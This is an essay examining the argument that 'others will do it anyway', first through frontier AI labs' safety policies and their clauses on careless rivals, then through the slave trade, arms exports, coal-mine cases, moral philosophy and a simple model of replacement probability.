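Anthropic's new policy involves softer commitments and more disclosure. The company publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside reviewers must examine the report in some cases.

The policy also sets conditions on Anthropic's use of the "others will continue" argument. Anthropic calls this "marginal risk analysis", the claim that its own systems add relatively little danger given the danger other companies' systems already pose. If Anthropic relies on this claim when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' abilities and precautions, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the claim plays a major role,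 the board and the trust must also approve the report. Few other companies have written down what they would have to show before using this argument, but Anthropic still judges for itself whether its argument is good enough.

The remaining promise to delay is in Appendix A and applies mainly to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, the company tests for this ability only in AI research.

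| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can strongly argue that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall precautions, delaying until it can |
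| One competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table omits the important case, in which Anthropic and two rivals are close together and one of the rivals is careless. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. Armstrong's model also predicts the least caution in this situation. In addition, the first two rows require "clear" or "strong" evidence, but competitors keep most of the relevant information secret. If the evidence is unclear, Anthropic remains free to continue.

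### Criticism and defence

itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, notes that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the same month as it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing is awkward, but it does not show that investors asked for the change, and Anthropic's stated reasons would have applied without them.

A more serious objection is that Anthropic gave up the promise before the promise had made it lose its lead. Anthropic admits in the policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others race on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". A commitment to pause is useful mainly when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage, so a company that withdraws it as that point approaches gives rivals and governments little reason to trust the next one. Anthropic's experience also suggests that some restraint is practical. It acted on its own in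 May 2025 when it introduced stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons, at what it called reasonable cost.

In an interview with TIME, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by pointing to competitors "blazing ahead". The policy itself contains a better defence. If Anthropic would not have stopped, its promise to stop misled people, and governments might have relied on it. An honest conditional promise makes it clear to governments that they need to act. It is also hard to say that a company should keep a promise it believes will make the world more dangerous.

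That defence explains why Anthropic would not promise an indefinite pause, but not why it could not promise a short one. The policy's argument is about whether to stop or continue. A fixed delay, say two months for every highly capable model, would use up a limited part of Anthropic's lead and still give it time for tests. The revised policy contains no such unconditional minimum.

### The policy in force and its first test

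Anthropic has amended the policy several times since February. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, says Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing even in cases that Appendix A does not cover. These amendments make clear that the policy does not forbid unilateral restraint, but a company is always free to pause, so they add no obligation.

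Anthropic also revised the threshold for automated research, on which the definition of "highly capable" depends. Under the February version, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under the July version, the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation, in a way that seems likely to accelerate it further. Anthropic said that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI was keeping it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been.

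On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*) found the statement in an amendment to the share filing, but no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold.

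In August, Anthropic reported that progress was accelerating by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed that threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts, saying they could help other developers move faster. Competition thus also limits what outsiders can learn about whether a safety threshold has been met.

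Crossing the line commits Anthropic to several measures regardless of what rivals do. It plans to log all its critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats, carry out ambitious security research, and test its models' behaviour systematically. The first row of Appendix A would require it to slow down only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model. This would be hard to show because open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI reported by Yeni Şafak.

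### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger in the world has changed. It must also acknowledge the change to its requirements publicly, judge that this change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

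The minimum these conditions set depends on what other developers do. If the least careful developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could satisfy the last condition with very few. The condition about overall risk is a stronger limit, but the no-difference version of the argument could weaken it. Once a dangerous system is freely available, another one may seem to add little risk. Open models make this a practical problem, because anyone who downloads one can remove its protections. A single such release could be enough for OpenAI to invoke the clause.

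Google DeepMind made a similar but less precise statement in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said they would work for society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

The clauses differ in how many rivals it takes to change a company's behaviour. OpenAI may relax its precautions if one developer is careless, whereas the second promise in Appendix A binds Anthropic only if every competitor with a highly capable model is careful. In both cases the least careful developer has the most influence. If all three companies waited for evidence that the others were being careful, none would take the stricter measures, though each could still be keeping to its policy. They would be like players in an assurance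 game who do not trust each other enough to hold back.

### The race to the top

Competition can also spread good practice. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) attributes this "race to the top" to "market-like forces". Rivals can copy published safety techniques, and good practices attract good researchers, so companies that lose those researchers have to respond. Amodei says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

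There is some evidence that one company's example can influence others. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its first one within a few months, and some companies later introduced filters against biological weapons like its own. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks. These laws do more than an example can because they also apply to companies that don't care about their reputation.

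But the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so some of them had a reason to write one regardless of Anthropic's example. That example may have influenced the content of their policies more than the decision to write them. Amodei has an interest in his account of hiring being true, and he gives no figures or named cases that others could check.

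Clauses that weaken safety policies have also spread. Anthropic's footnote on careless rivals appeared in October 2024, Google DeepMind's statement in February 2025 and OpenAI's clause in April 2025. There's no proof that any of the companies copied another, and all three faced the same problem. But the same is true of the safety frameworks, so anyone who counts their spread as a success for the race to the top should be willing to count the spread of these clauses against it.

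The race to the top also works only for precautions outsiders can see, and they can't see how long a company spends on testing. A precaution that takes little time, such as a filter, is also easier to copy than one that takes months. Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company will be a useful test of the race to the top, because it is more demanding than publishing a document. The White House has since called for similar steps across the industry, which may make it hard to tell whether companies follow because of competition or because the government asked.

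Amodei says a leading company can do more to improve other companies' safety practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Nobody has measured whether the safeguards that rivals adopted because of Anthropic outweigh the speed they gained because of it.

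## Why "others will do it anyway" can excuse almost anything

Anthropic and OpenAI both allow for taking fewer precautions when a rival is careless. People defended the slave trade, arms exports and new coal mines with similar reasoning long before frontier AI existed. In those disputes, historians, courts and later events have tested the claim that somebody else would step in.

### The argument in premises

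The no-difference version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If I do not do this, someone else will.
2. The harm will then be at least as great as if I had done it.
3. A harm makes an act wrong only if the harm would have been smaller without the act.
4. So this harm does not make it wrong for me to act.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first two are predictions about other people and the third is a moral claim, but most people who make the argument state only the first. In the worse-hands version, the harm would be greater if someone else did it, and one ought to prevent the greater harm, so going ahead becomes a duty and not just permissible. The lost-influence version adds that taking part gives a person the power to reduce the harm others do.

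None of these premises depends on what the act is or how bad it is. If someone else is certain to do it in my place, the harm is the same whether I act or not, so my acting adds none. This is as true of breaking a window as of starting a war. A slave trader, an arms dealer and a careless laboratory can therefore all use the same argument.

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons and a government that sells arms to South Africa under apartheid. If "others will do it anyway" excuses them, Glover points out, it also excuses a hired killer, a gas-chamber attendant and the chief torturer of the South African police, because someone else will always take those jobs.

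Every competitor can also make the argument at the same time. Suppose ten companies could each sell electric batons to a police force that tortures prisoners. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would make the sale, yet if all ten refused, the police would have no batons. The excuse also gets stronger when a company's rivals are less scrupulous, since the company can be more certain that one of them would make the sale.

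### The slave trade

On April 2, 1792, William Wilberforce asked the House of Commons to end Britain's part in the Atlantic slave trade. *Debate on a Motion for the Abolition of the Slave-Trade* (1792) counts 508 petitions in favour. Opponents replied that other nations would take over whatever trade Britain gave up, so Britain would lose the business and Africans would gain nothing.

The prime minister, William Pitt, answered that no such evil could end if every nation waited for all the others to agree. He added that foreigners could use the argument against Britain with more justice, because Britain was so deeply involved in the slave trade. If Parliament investigated the trade at length and then kept it, other countries would conclude that Britain saw nothing wrong with it. Pitt was challenging the assumption that rivals' choices are fixed, since Britain's conduct would affect theirs.

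Wilberforce's opening speech suggests a different weakness in the argument, which assumes that the harm would be just as great if others took over the trade. He argued that the constant arrival of new captives kept enslaved people in British colonies degraded and made rebellion more likely, and noted that Jamaica had nearly 300,000 enslaved people and about 20,000 white inhabitants. A Portuguese ship that sold captives in Brazil would not cause that harm in Jamaica. So even if other traders carried as many captives as British ships had, some people could still be better off.

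The Commons voted by 230 to 85 to abolish the slave trade "gradually", and then did little. African Business' *Slavery British MPs in their own words* (2011) reprints an 1806 speech in which a member complained that even the politician who most wanted to prolong the trade had proposed ending it by 1800. The member had also heard people say that no Act of Parliament could end the trade.

Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807. Denmark had already stopped, and the United States banned the import of captives from 1808. Opponents of abolition had predicted that other countries would continue the trade, and for decades they were largely right. Portuguese, Brazilian, Spanish and French ships carried on, and by historians' estimates about a quarter of the Africans taken across the Atlantic were shipped after 1807. Traders carried about 1.8 million people between 1826 and 1850, compared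 with about 2 million in the last quarter of the eighteenth century. Much of this later trade came from the growth of sugar in Cuba and coffee in Brazil, so the figures do not show how many of the voyages replaced British ones.

The prediction failed over a longer period. British patrols seized about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, and Britain pressed other governments to sign treaties against the trade, which ended in the 1860s. It could hardly have done either while its own merchants were still trading. Withdrawing gave Britain influence over its rivals, contrary to the lost-influence argument. But Britain had the world's strongest navy, and a small country that withdrew might have been able to influence others only by example.

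### Arms exports

In July 2002 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said that if Britain closed its defence industry, the result would be "that someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* uses this remark as its example of the argument. In 2014, after Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on peaceful pro-democracy protesters, the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the gas's origin "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought it from the United States.

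In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, the political theorist James Christensen quotes Hammond and calls the claim that others will do it anyway the "inconsequence argument". He explains that the existence of other willing sellers does not prove that a sale makes no difference. An exporter would also need to know how much the others can supply, when, at what price, and whether their governments might refuse a licence. If British weapons are cheaper, the buyer can afford more of them or spend the savings on something else. Since a buyer normally chooses a supplier for a reason, such as price or quality, Christensen thinks officials should start by presuming that a sale does make a difference.

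The British government could not have met this standard in Hong Kong. In July 2015 it issued an open licence that let a company sell the territory unlimited quantities of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment. The value of sales under this type of licence is not recorded, and without knowing how much it had allowed the company to sell, the government could not know that the sales changed nothing.

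Christensen also distinguishes exporters who sell only when they expect a sale to make no difference from those who would sell regardless. Both can give the same excuse, but only the first group is sincere. One can tell them apart by asking what they would do if the other sellers withdrew.

Some countries did restrict sales to Hong Kong. Britain stopped issuing new licences for crowd-control equipment in June 2019, though it did not revoke existing ones. In November the United States, which Hammond had named as the alternative supplier, banned exports of tear gas to Hong Kong's police. By the end of the year, the police were also using tear gas from mainland China. Hammond was wrong to treat American supply as permanent, but right that the police could get tear gas from someone.

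Christensen's answer is meant to apply even where the weapons would have arrived anyway. People who learn that a foreign government has armed their oppressors may reasonably take it as a sign that their lives count for little, and Christensen treats this insult as an additional harm. But another seller would insult them too, so the argument seems strongest where the victims expected better of the country that made the sale. The insult also seems a small harm compared with what the weapons do.

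### Coal mines and market substitution

Mining companies make a version of this argument, which economists call market substitution. They say that if a government refuses a coal mine, customers will buy the same amount of coal elsewhere and emissions will not fall. Australian courts have reached different conclusions about the argument.

The New South Wales Land and Environment Court (2019) considered the proposed Rocky Hill mine, which would have produced coking coal for steelmaking. Over its life, the mine and the burning of its coal would have released at least 37.8 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, measured as carbon dioxide equivalent. The company, Gloucester Resources, relied on the economist Brian Fisher, who made both the no-difference and the worse-hands arguments. Fisher said that if the mine were refused, investment would flow to new mines in countries such as India and Indonesia,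 and emissions might rise because Australia's environmental standards were higher.

The judge, Brian Preston, rejected both claims for lack of evidence. The company had offered nothing on prices, or on the supply of and demand for substitutes, to show that a foreign mine would replace Rocky Hill. India had taxed coal and tightened its pollution rules, and developing countries might follow Australia's lead in refusing new mines, much as Pitt had hoped other nations would follow Britain. On the worse-hands claim, experts for both sides agreed that other Australian mines, already operating or approved, could meet the demand, so there was no need for production to move abroad.

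This last finding creates a difficulty for the judgment, because if other Australian mines could supply the same coal, steelmakers might burn just as much of it without Rocky Hill. An American decision that Preston cited partly answers this. In 2017 an appeals court rejected a federal agency's assumption that other coal would perfectly replace any coal it declined to lease, calling the assumption contrary to basic principles of supply and demand. Less supply normally raises the price, and some customers then buy less or switch to something else. Replacement is therefore usually partial, although steelmakers have fewer alternatives to coal than power stations do.

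Preston also saw a "logical flaw" in the argument. He wrote that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because some hypothetical development might cause it instead. This goes further than doubting the evidence, because it rejects the third premise, that a harm counts against an act only if the act increases it. A planning authority may reasonably judge a project this way, but people who judge acts by their results will not see a flaw in logic. Preston's main reasons for refusing the mine were its planning, visual and social impacts, which he found sufficient by themselves.

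The judgment also cites two other decisions about similar arguments. In 2017 a federal court in Montana criticised an agency for quantifying the economic benefits of expanding a coal mine but not the costs of its emissions. The agency had estimated the emissions but concluded that they would have no effect because other coal would be burned instead. If other mines would supply that coal, they would presumably provide many of the same benefits too. In 2018 an appeals court in The Hague rejected the Dutch government's defence that the country's emissions were too small to matter. The court reasoned that if this defence succeeded, every state could excuse itself by pointing to the others, and nobody would have an effective legal remedy.

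Adani, an Indian company, had more success with its much larger Carmichael mine in Queensland. Australia's environment minister approved the mine in October 2015. He reasoned that its effect on global emissions was uncertain, partly because its coal might displace coal from other suppliers. Two months later, in *Adani Mining Pty Ltd v Land Services of Coast and Country Inc* (2015), the Land Court of Queensland accepted that other coal would be burned if the mine did not go ahead. It recommended that the state also approve the mine, with conditions.

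Campaigners challenged the minister's decision in the Federal Court of Australia and lost (*Australian Conservation Foundation Incorporated v Minister for the Environment*, 2016). The judge, John Griffiths, stressed that he could review only whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was right. The campaigners also lost their appeal in August 2017, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Adani began exporting coal from the mine at the end of 2021.

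Uncertainty therefore hurt the company at Rocky Hill, which had to prove that others would replace its coal, but helped Adani, whose opponents had to show that the minister had broken the law. The argument was no harder to use for Adani's Carmichael mine, even though experts estimated that burning its coal would release 4.64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, more than 120 times Rocky Hill's total.

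Neither approach has settled the matter. In a case about Alpha, another Queensland mine, the state's Supreme Court let stand a finding that a new mine would not change overall global emissions (Conventus Law, 2015). According to Ecolex, the High Court did not endorse that reasoning but refused to hear a further appeal, which left campaigners little hope of winning on the point in Queensland. But in September 2019 New South Wales planners refused another large mine, Bylong, on climate reasoning similar to Preston's (*Gloucester Resources case*). In 2022 Queensland's Land Court recommended refusing a mine proposed by Waratah Coal after considering the emissions from its exported coal and the effects on human rights (Carter Newell, *Queensland Land Court Considers Scope 3 Emissions and Human Rights Impacts*, 2022).

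### What else the choice changes

All three disputes were mainly about whether others would really step in. Glover asks what follows if they would. A scientist who knows that someone equally able will take the chemical-weapons job still has other consequences to consider. Anyone who cares enough to hesitate could probably find more useful research to do, whereas the rival candidate might not look for any. Refusing on principle may slightly change what colleagues consider respectable, and it lets the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite.

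The job may also change the person who takes it. A scientist who accepts it in order to slow the research by working slowly has to deceive colleagues every day, and Glover doubts that people can keep such a habit out of the rest of their lives. This is a serious problem for anyone who joins a project to restrain it from within.

Some of these side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. When people see others abandoning a currency, they trust it less, so more of them abandon it. Likewise, when a company cites its rivals as a reason to carry on, it gives them another reason to do the same. The prediction that others will continue can then come true partly because people keep making it.

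Glover does not think side effects always outweigh the benefits of taking the job. He accepts that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may influence nobody, and that taking the job might then do more good than harm. That conclusion would be much harder to reach for a leading AI company, because rivals, governments and researchers all watch what it does.

### Harm that people do together

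The third premise is doubtful whenever several people cause a harm together. In one of Glover's examples, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. A week later, after some moral doubts, they return and each takes one bean from each of the 100 villagers' bowls, which hold 100 beans each. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that a contribution too small to notice counts as its fraction of the whole harm, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

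*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a similar case in which each of a thousand torturers presses a button that adds an imperceptible amount to the pain of a thousand victims. In another case, two people shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If the third premise were true, neither would have acted wrongly, which is absurd. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it is "one of a set of acts that together harm other people", even if it makes no difference alone.

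This objection is strong when several parties are already acting. Frontier developers who race at the same time are more like the two shooters than like a person whose job would go to the next applicant. The objection is weaker against someone with a single replacement waiting, because the replacement has not yet done anything and so there is no existing set of acts to join.

### Responsibility for one's own part

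Other philosophers object that the argument ignores the difference between doing something yourself and someone else doing it. Bernard Williams gives the best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with small children and poor health, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who has no such objection and will probably pursue the research more zealously.

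George therefore faces the worse-hands version of the argument. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone's welfare, seems to require George to accept the job. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer, and that something is wrong with a theory that makes the question easy. He thinks people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and that a theory attacks George's integrity if it requires him to set aside the convictions that shape his life whenever other people's plans make that useful.

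Glover discusses a similar idea, which he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle. The Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to take part in them. Holly Elmore, the director of the campaign group PauseAI US, holds that every actor is morally obliged not to advance dangerous AI capabilities, whether or not everyone else stops. She also has a practical reason, since she thinks a pause by one country would make the world safer by slowing everyone.

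Glover's main objection is that this principle can put one's own purity ahead of other people's lives. He tests it on another of Williams's examples, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, kills the other one. If Jim refuses on principle, nineteen people die whom he could have saved. Williams himself doubted only that it was obvious Jim should shoot. Glover would admire a Jim who could not bring himself to shoot, but not one who refused in order to protect his integrity.

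Christensen discusses a variation by the philosopher Victor Tadros that shows how much the case for killing depends on saving the other nineteen villagers. The soldier plans to kill only one villager and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, but killing for jellybeans is surely wrong. Christensen points out that many arms exporters differ from Jim because they only foresee harm and do not intend it. AI developers can say the same. But anyone who goes ahead for profit is closer to Jim killing for jellybeans than to Jim killing to save nineteen people.

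### Why abuse does not refute the argument

Showing that wrongdoers such as slave traders could use an argument does not show that it fails for everyone, because an argument is unsound only if a premise is false or the conclusion does not follow. The slave trader's argument may fail because its second premise was false in the long run, or because selling people is wrong no matter what others do. Neither reason automatically applies to a different act.

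Sometimes the argument is plainly right. Parfit imagines 100 trapped miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform. Three people are already on their way, and a fourth will take the last place if I don't. I could instead save ten other people elsewhere by myself. If I join the rescue because my "share" would be 25 lives, those ten people die and no more miners are saved. I should go and save the ten because someone else will take my place on the platform.

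People who weigh outcomes must therefore consider what others will do. Glover rejects the common alternative of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, partly because following it can be disastrous. A country in a nuclear standoff might disarm because universal disarmament would be best, and then be destroyed by a rival that had kept its weapons. Even many people who believe in strict moral limits on killing consider whether the victim would be killed anyway. Christensen notes that they often permit Jim to shoot one of the twenty captives but would forbid him to kill a person in the next village, whom the soldiers had no plans to harm.

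The risk that people will abuse the argument still matters in practice. Lecture notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) describe the worry that people would "rationalize all sorts of terrible behavior" if they accepted it. Glover replies that a person could then consistently follow the argument in private without recommending it to others. That may work for an individual scientist, but a company or government that asks the public to trust its reasons cannot keep them secret.

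MacIntosh (2022), in *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, defends the weapons industry but regards most of the rules governing it as absolutely binding. MacIntosh proposes a principle for identifying the few cases where a rule may bend, and wants the industry's employees to learn it. A defender of AI racing could accept the same approach. Anyone can make the "others will continue" argument, and those who make it usually profit from going ahead, so the argument alone tells a listener very little. The speaker also needs to supply evidence that a slave trader or a careless company could not.

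### Premises that would separate good cases from bad

Several additions would make the argument harder to abuse. The table applies them to a frontier developer that wants to build a dangerous system.

| Added premise | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|
| Replacement is likely and soon | Particular rivals have the means and the intention to build an equally dangerous system at about the same time |
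| Taking part does not add to the harm | Its own work does not speed rivals up, lower their prices or make their conduct seem more acceptable |
| Benefits count in the same way as harms | It claims credit only for benefits that rivals would not have delivered |
| No better option exists | It could not do more good by delaying, persuading rivals or helping to arrange a joint limit |
| It would stop if stopping helped | It has said publicly what evidence about its rivals would make it hold back |
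| Replacement can excuse an act of this kind | The act is not one that people must refuse whatever others do |

The first two premises concern evidence, and they rule out many common uses of the argument. The argument fails for Britain's open licence for Hong Kong because the government had no record of what it was permitting. Anthropic's policy of publishing what it knows about competitors before relying on their carelessness as a justification partly satisfies the first premise, but not the second.

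People often apply this argument to harms but not to benefits. If a company says its dangerous system makes no difference because others would build it, it cannot also say the world needs its system to cure diseases, unless it can explain why its rivals' systems would not cure them. It may answer, for instance, that its products are safer, but then it is arguing that the technology would otherwise be in worse hands, and it has to show that this difference outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the race.

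The fifth premise separates companies that use the argument sincerely from those that don't, much as Christensen distinguishes two kinds of exporter. A company that says it races only because others do should welcome a way for them all to stop together, and should help create one. If it lobbies against every such proposal, its rivals are probably not its real reason for continuing.

Only the sixth premise concerns how bad the act itself is, and people will disagree about it most. Glover would leave it out because he thinks lists of absolute prohibitions are hard to justify and can block every way of escaping a disaster. Williams thinks George can have good reason to refuse even when all the other premises hold. A middle position would require stronger evidence as the possible harm grows. A company could then release a slightly flawed chatbot on a reasonable guess about its competitors, but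 it would need something close to proof before risking a catastrophe.

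## What one developer's restraint changes

Whether restraint does any good depends on how likely a replacement is and how much harm the replacement would do. Let *h* be the harm if a developer goes ahead, *h′* the harm if a substitute does so instead, and *r* the replacement probability. Going ahead causes harm of *h*, and holding back leads to an expected harm of *r* × *h′*. Restraint therefore prevents

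*h* − *r* × *h′*

units of harm, and makes things worse if this number is negative. The table takes *h* as 10 and *r* as 0.9.

| Situation | Calculation | Effect of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| The substitute would do equal harm (*h′* = 10) | 10 − 0.9 × 10 | Prevents 1 unit |
| The substitute is less careful (*h′* = 12) | 10 − 0.9 × 12 | Adds 0.8 units |
| The substitute is less careful, but the developer would also speed up rivals by taking part, which adds 1 unit | 10 + 1 − 0.9 × 12 | Prevents 0.2 units |

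In the first row, holding back still prevents a tenth of the harm, which is a great deal if the harm is a catastrophe. The no-difference version of the argument is true only if replacement is certain. The worse-hands version requires the substitute to be more than 1/*r* times as harmful, which is about 11% more harmful if *r* is 0.9 and twice as harmful if *r* is 0.5.

When *r* is close to 1, the net effect of restraint is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If *h′* in the second row were 11 instead of 12, restraint would prevent 0.1 units of harm instead of adding 0.8. Few people could estimate a hypothetical competitor's harm that precisely.

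### What the sum leaves out

The formula treats replacement as instant. Suppose a system would do one unit of harm a month for ten months, and a substitute is certain to appear after three months. Restraint then prevents three units of harm, even though *r* is 1. When the harm is a single disaster, a delay prevents it only if somebody uses the time to make the substitute safer.

The formula also assumes that one supplier takes another's place, as with a job or a contract. Frontier developers mostly work side by side, and a rival that would have carried on anyway does not replace one that stops. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 23%, and it falls to about 19% if one stops and the others carry on as before. The others cancel this benefit only if they become more dangerous as a result, for instance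 by hiring the researchers who leave. The benefit also shrinks if all five share the same flaw, because four developers could then cause the disaster as easily as five.

A refusal can change what other companies do later. In the second row of the table, restraint adds 0.8 units of harm. If the refusal also had a 10% chance of leading another company to avoid a separate harm of 10 units, it would prevent 1 unit of expected harm, and restraint would reduce expected harm by 0.2 units overall. Staying involved can also influence other companies. If it gave the developer a 10% chance of talking a rival out of that separate harm, leaving would give up a 1-unit reduction in expected harm.

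### Why replacement depends on how rivals reason

The replacement probability can be as high as 0.9 even when each competitor is reluctant. If ten companies could take over a contract, and each has an independent 20% chance of wanting to, the chance that at least one does is 89%. A company that refuses the contract then prevents, on average, only 1.1 of its 10 units of harm. If the refusal made the work less respectable and halved each company's chance to 10%, the replacement probability would fall to 65%, and the refusal would prevent 3.5 units on average.

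That calculation assumes that the companies decide independently, but they watch one another. Suppose three companies could each make the same sale, which would do 10 units of harm, and each would give up the profit if refusing prevented at least 2 units. If each believes there is a 90% chance that someone else will sell, it expects to prevent only 1 unit by refusing. All three are then willing to sell, so the true replacement probability is 1. If each puts the chance at 10%, it expects to prevent 9 units, so all three refuse and the true probability is 0. Only the companies' beliefs differ between the two cases. This is an assurance game, and it shows how the spirals that Glover describes can start.

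Some rivals would go ahead even if everyone else refused, so no promise or example can lower *r* below the level they set. Anyone estimating *r* should therefore distinguish them from rivals that would go ahead only because they expect others to.

### The case for and against a careful laboratory

Anthropic's founders gave the best-known justification for joining the race to improve it. Amodei writes that by 2016 he was working on AI's risks and was unsure whether to be in the field. He rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because he thought the danger depended on how people built it. Since many actors could build powerful AI, he reasoned that a careful company could lower the risk from everyone's models through a race to the top and by arguing for good rules, leaving the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist. He adds that this does not mean rushing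 to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

This argument does not require a high replacement probability. Suppose Anthropic's rivals would do 100 units of harm without it, and its own models add 10. If its example and research cut the rivals' harm by 15%, total harm is 5 units lower than it would be without Anthropic. But if competition from Anthropic also makes its rivals hurry, adding 5 units to their harm, the gain disappears. The case therefore depends on the sizes of these two effects on the rivals' harm, and people who agree about everything else can easily disagree about them.

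Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This partly meets the requirement that a sincere company say what would make it hold back, though his condition is about the technology rather than what rivals do.

In 2022, Grace noted that many people worried about AI safety had joined companies that advance AI capabilities, and that some were running them. Grace suspects that people tend to treat any pressure greater than zero as irresistible, which in the formula means rounding *r* up to 1. In this view, they dismiss a delay as worthless if it cannot last forever, and a rule if it would miss some dangerous projects.

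Grace's evidence is that people often leave valuable technologies alone. Few countries pursue genetic modification of people, although it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. Sometimes people neglect a technology without deciding to hold back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

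These examples fit 2021, when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, better than they fit 2026. Several companies now have the money, staff and computing power to build frontier models, so one that dropped out today would leave a smaller gap. But Anthropic's founding helped create this situation, and in Armstrong's model another strong team usually raises the risk. Grace also points out that it's no use for a careful company to win the race if it doesn't know how to make a powerful system safe.

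Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and chose not to release it, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Later critics of Anthropic have focused on what it did once it had a product. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat competing models on most common tests, and some people objected because they had understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward. Supporters can cite the 2022 decision as evidence of care, but it also suggests that one company's caution may not delay the race for long.

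### Google and Project Maven

Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. Military contracts are easier to study because records often show who took over when a company refused.

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to find people and vehicles in drone footage. Google was one of its suppliers. When Google's involvement became public in March 2018, several employees resigned and thousands signed a petition, as The Intercept (2019) reported. Google's executives had played the work down as a $9 million contract, but the company expected it to bring in $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018). Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

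Google was very likely to be replaced from the start, because other technology giants had wanted the same work. By March 2019 the defence start-up Anduril had a Maven contract, according to Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019). Data Center Dynamics reports that Microsoft began related work in 2019 and Amazon in 2020, under contracts worth about $30 million and $20 million respectively. Little is public about the terms of these contracts, so it isn't clear whether the new suppliers were more or less careful than Google.

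Replacing Google as a supplier to Project Maven left no obvious gap. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book about Maven, Google's algorithms supported the project in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them, with a different company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

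One member of the Maven team thinks Google's resistance did cause a delay, and that people died because of it. He wrote that the ten civilians killed by a US drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul would have lived if the military had been using Maven's AI on its drone footage sooner. This is hard to check, and more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. But if better targeting saves civilians, delaying it does harm, so people can disagree about whether *h* is positive at all. A Google engineer who had opposed the work told Manson that people always say it will save lives and "don't really specify how".

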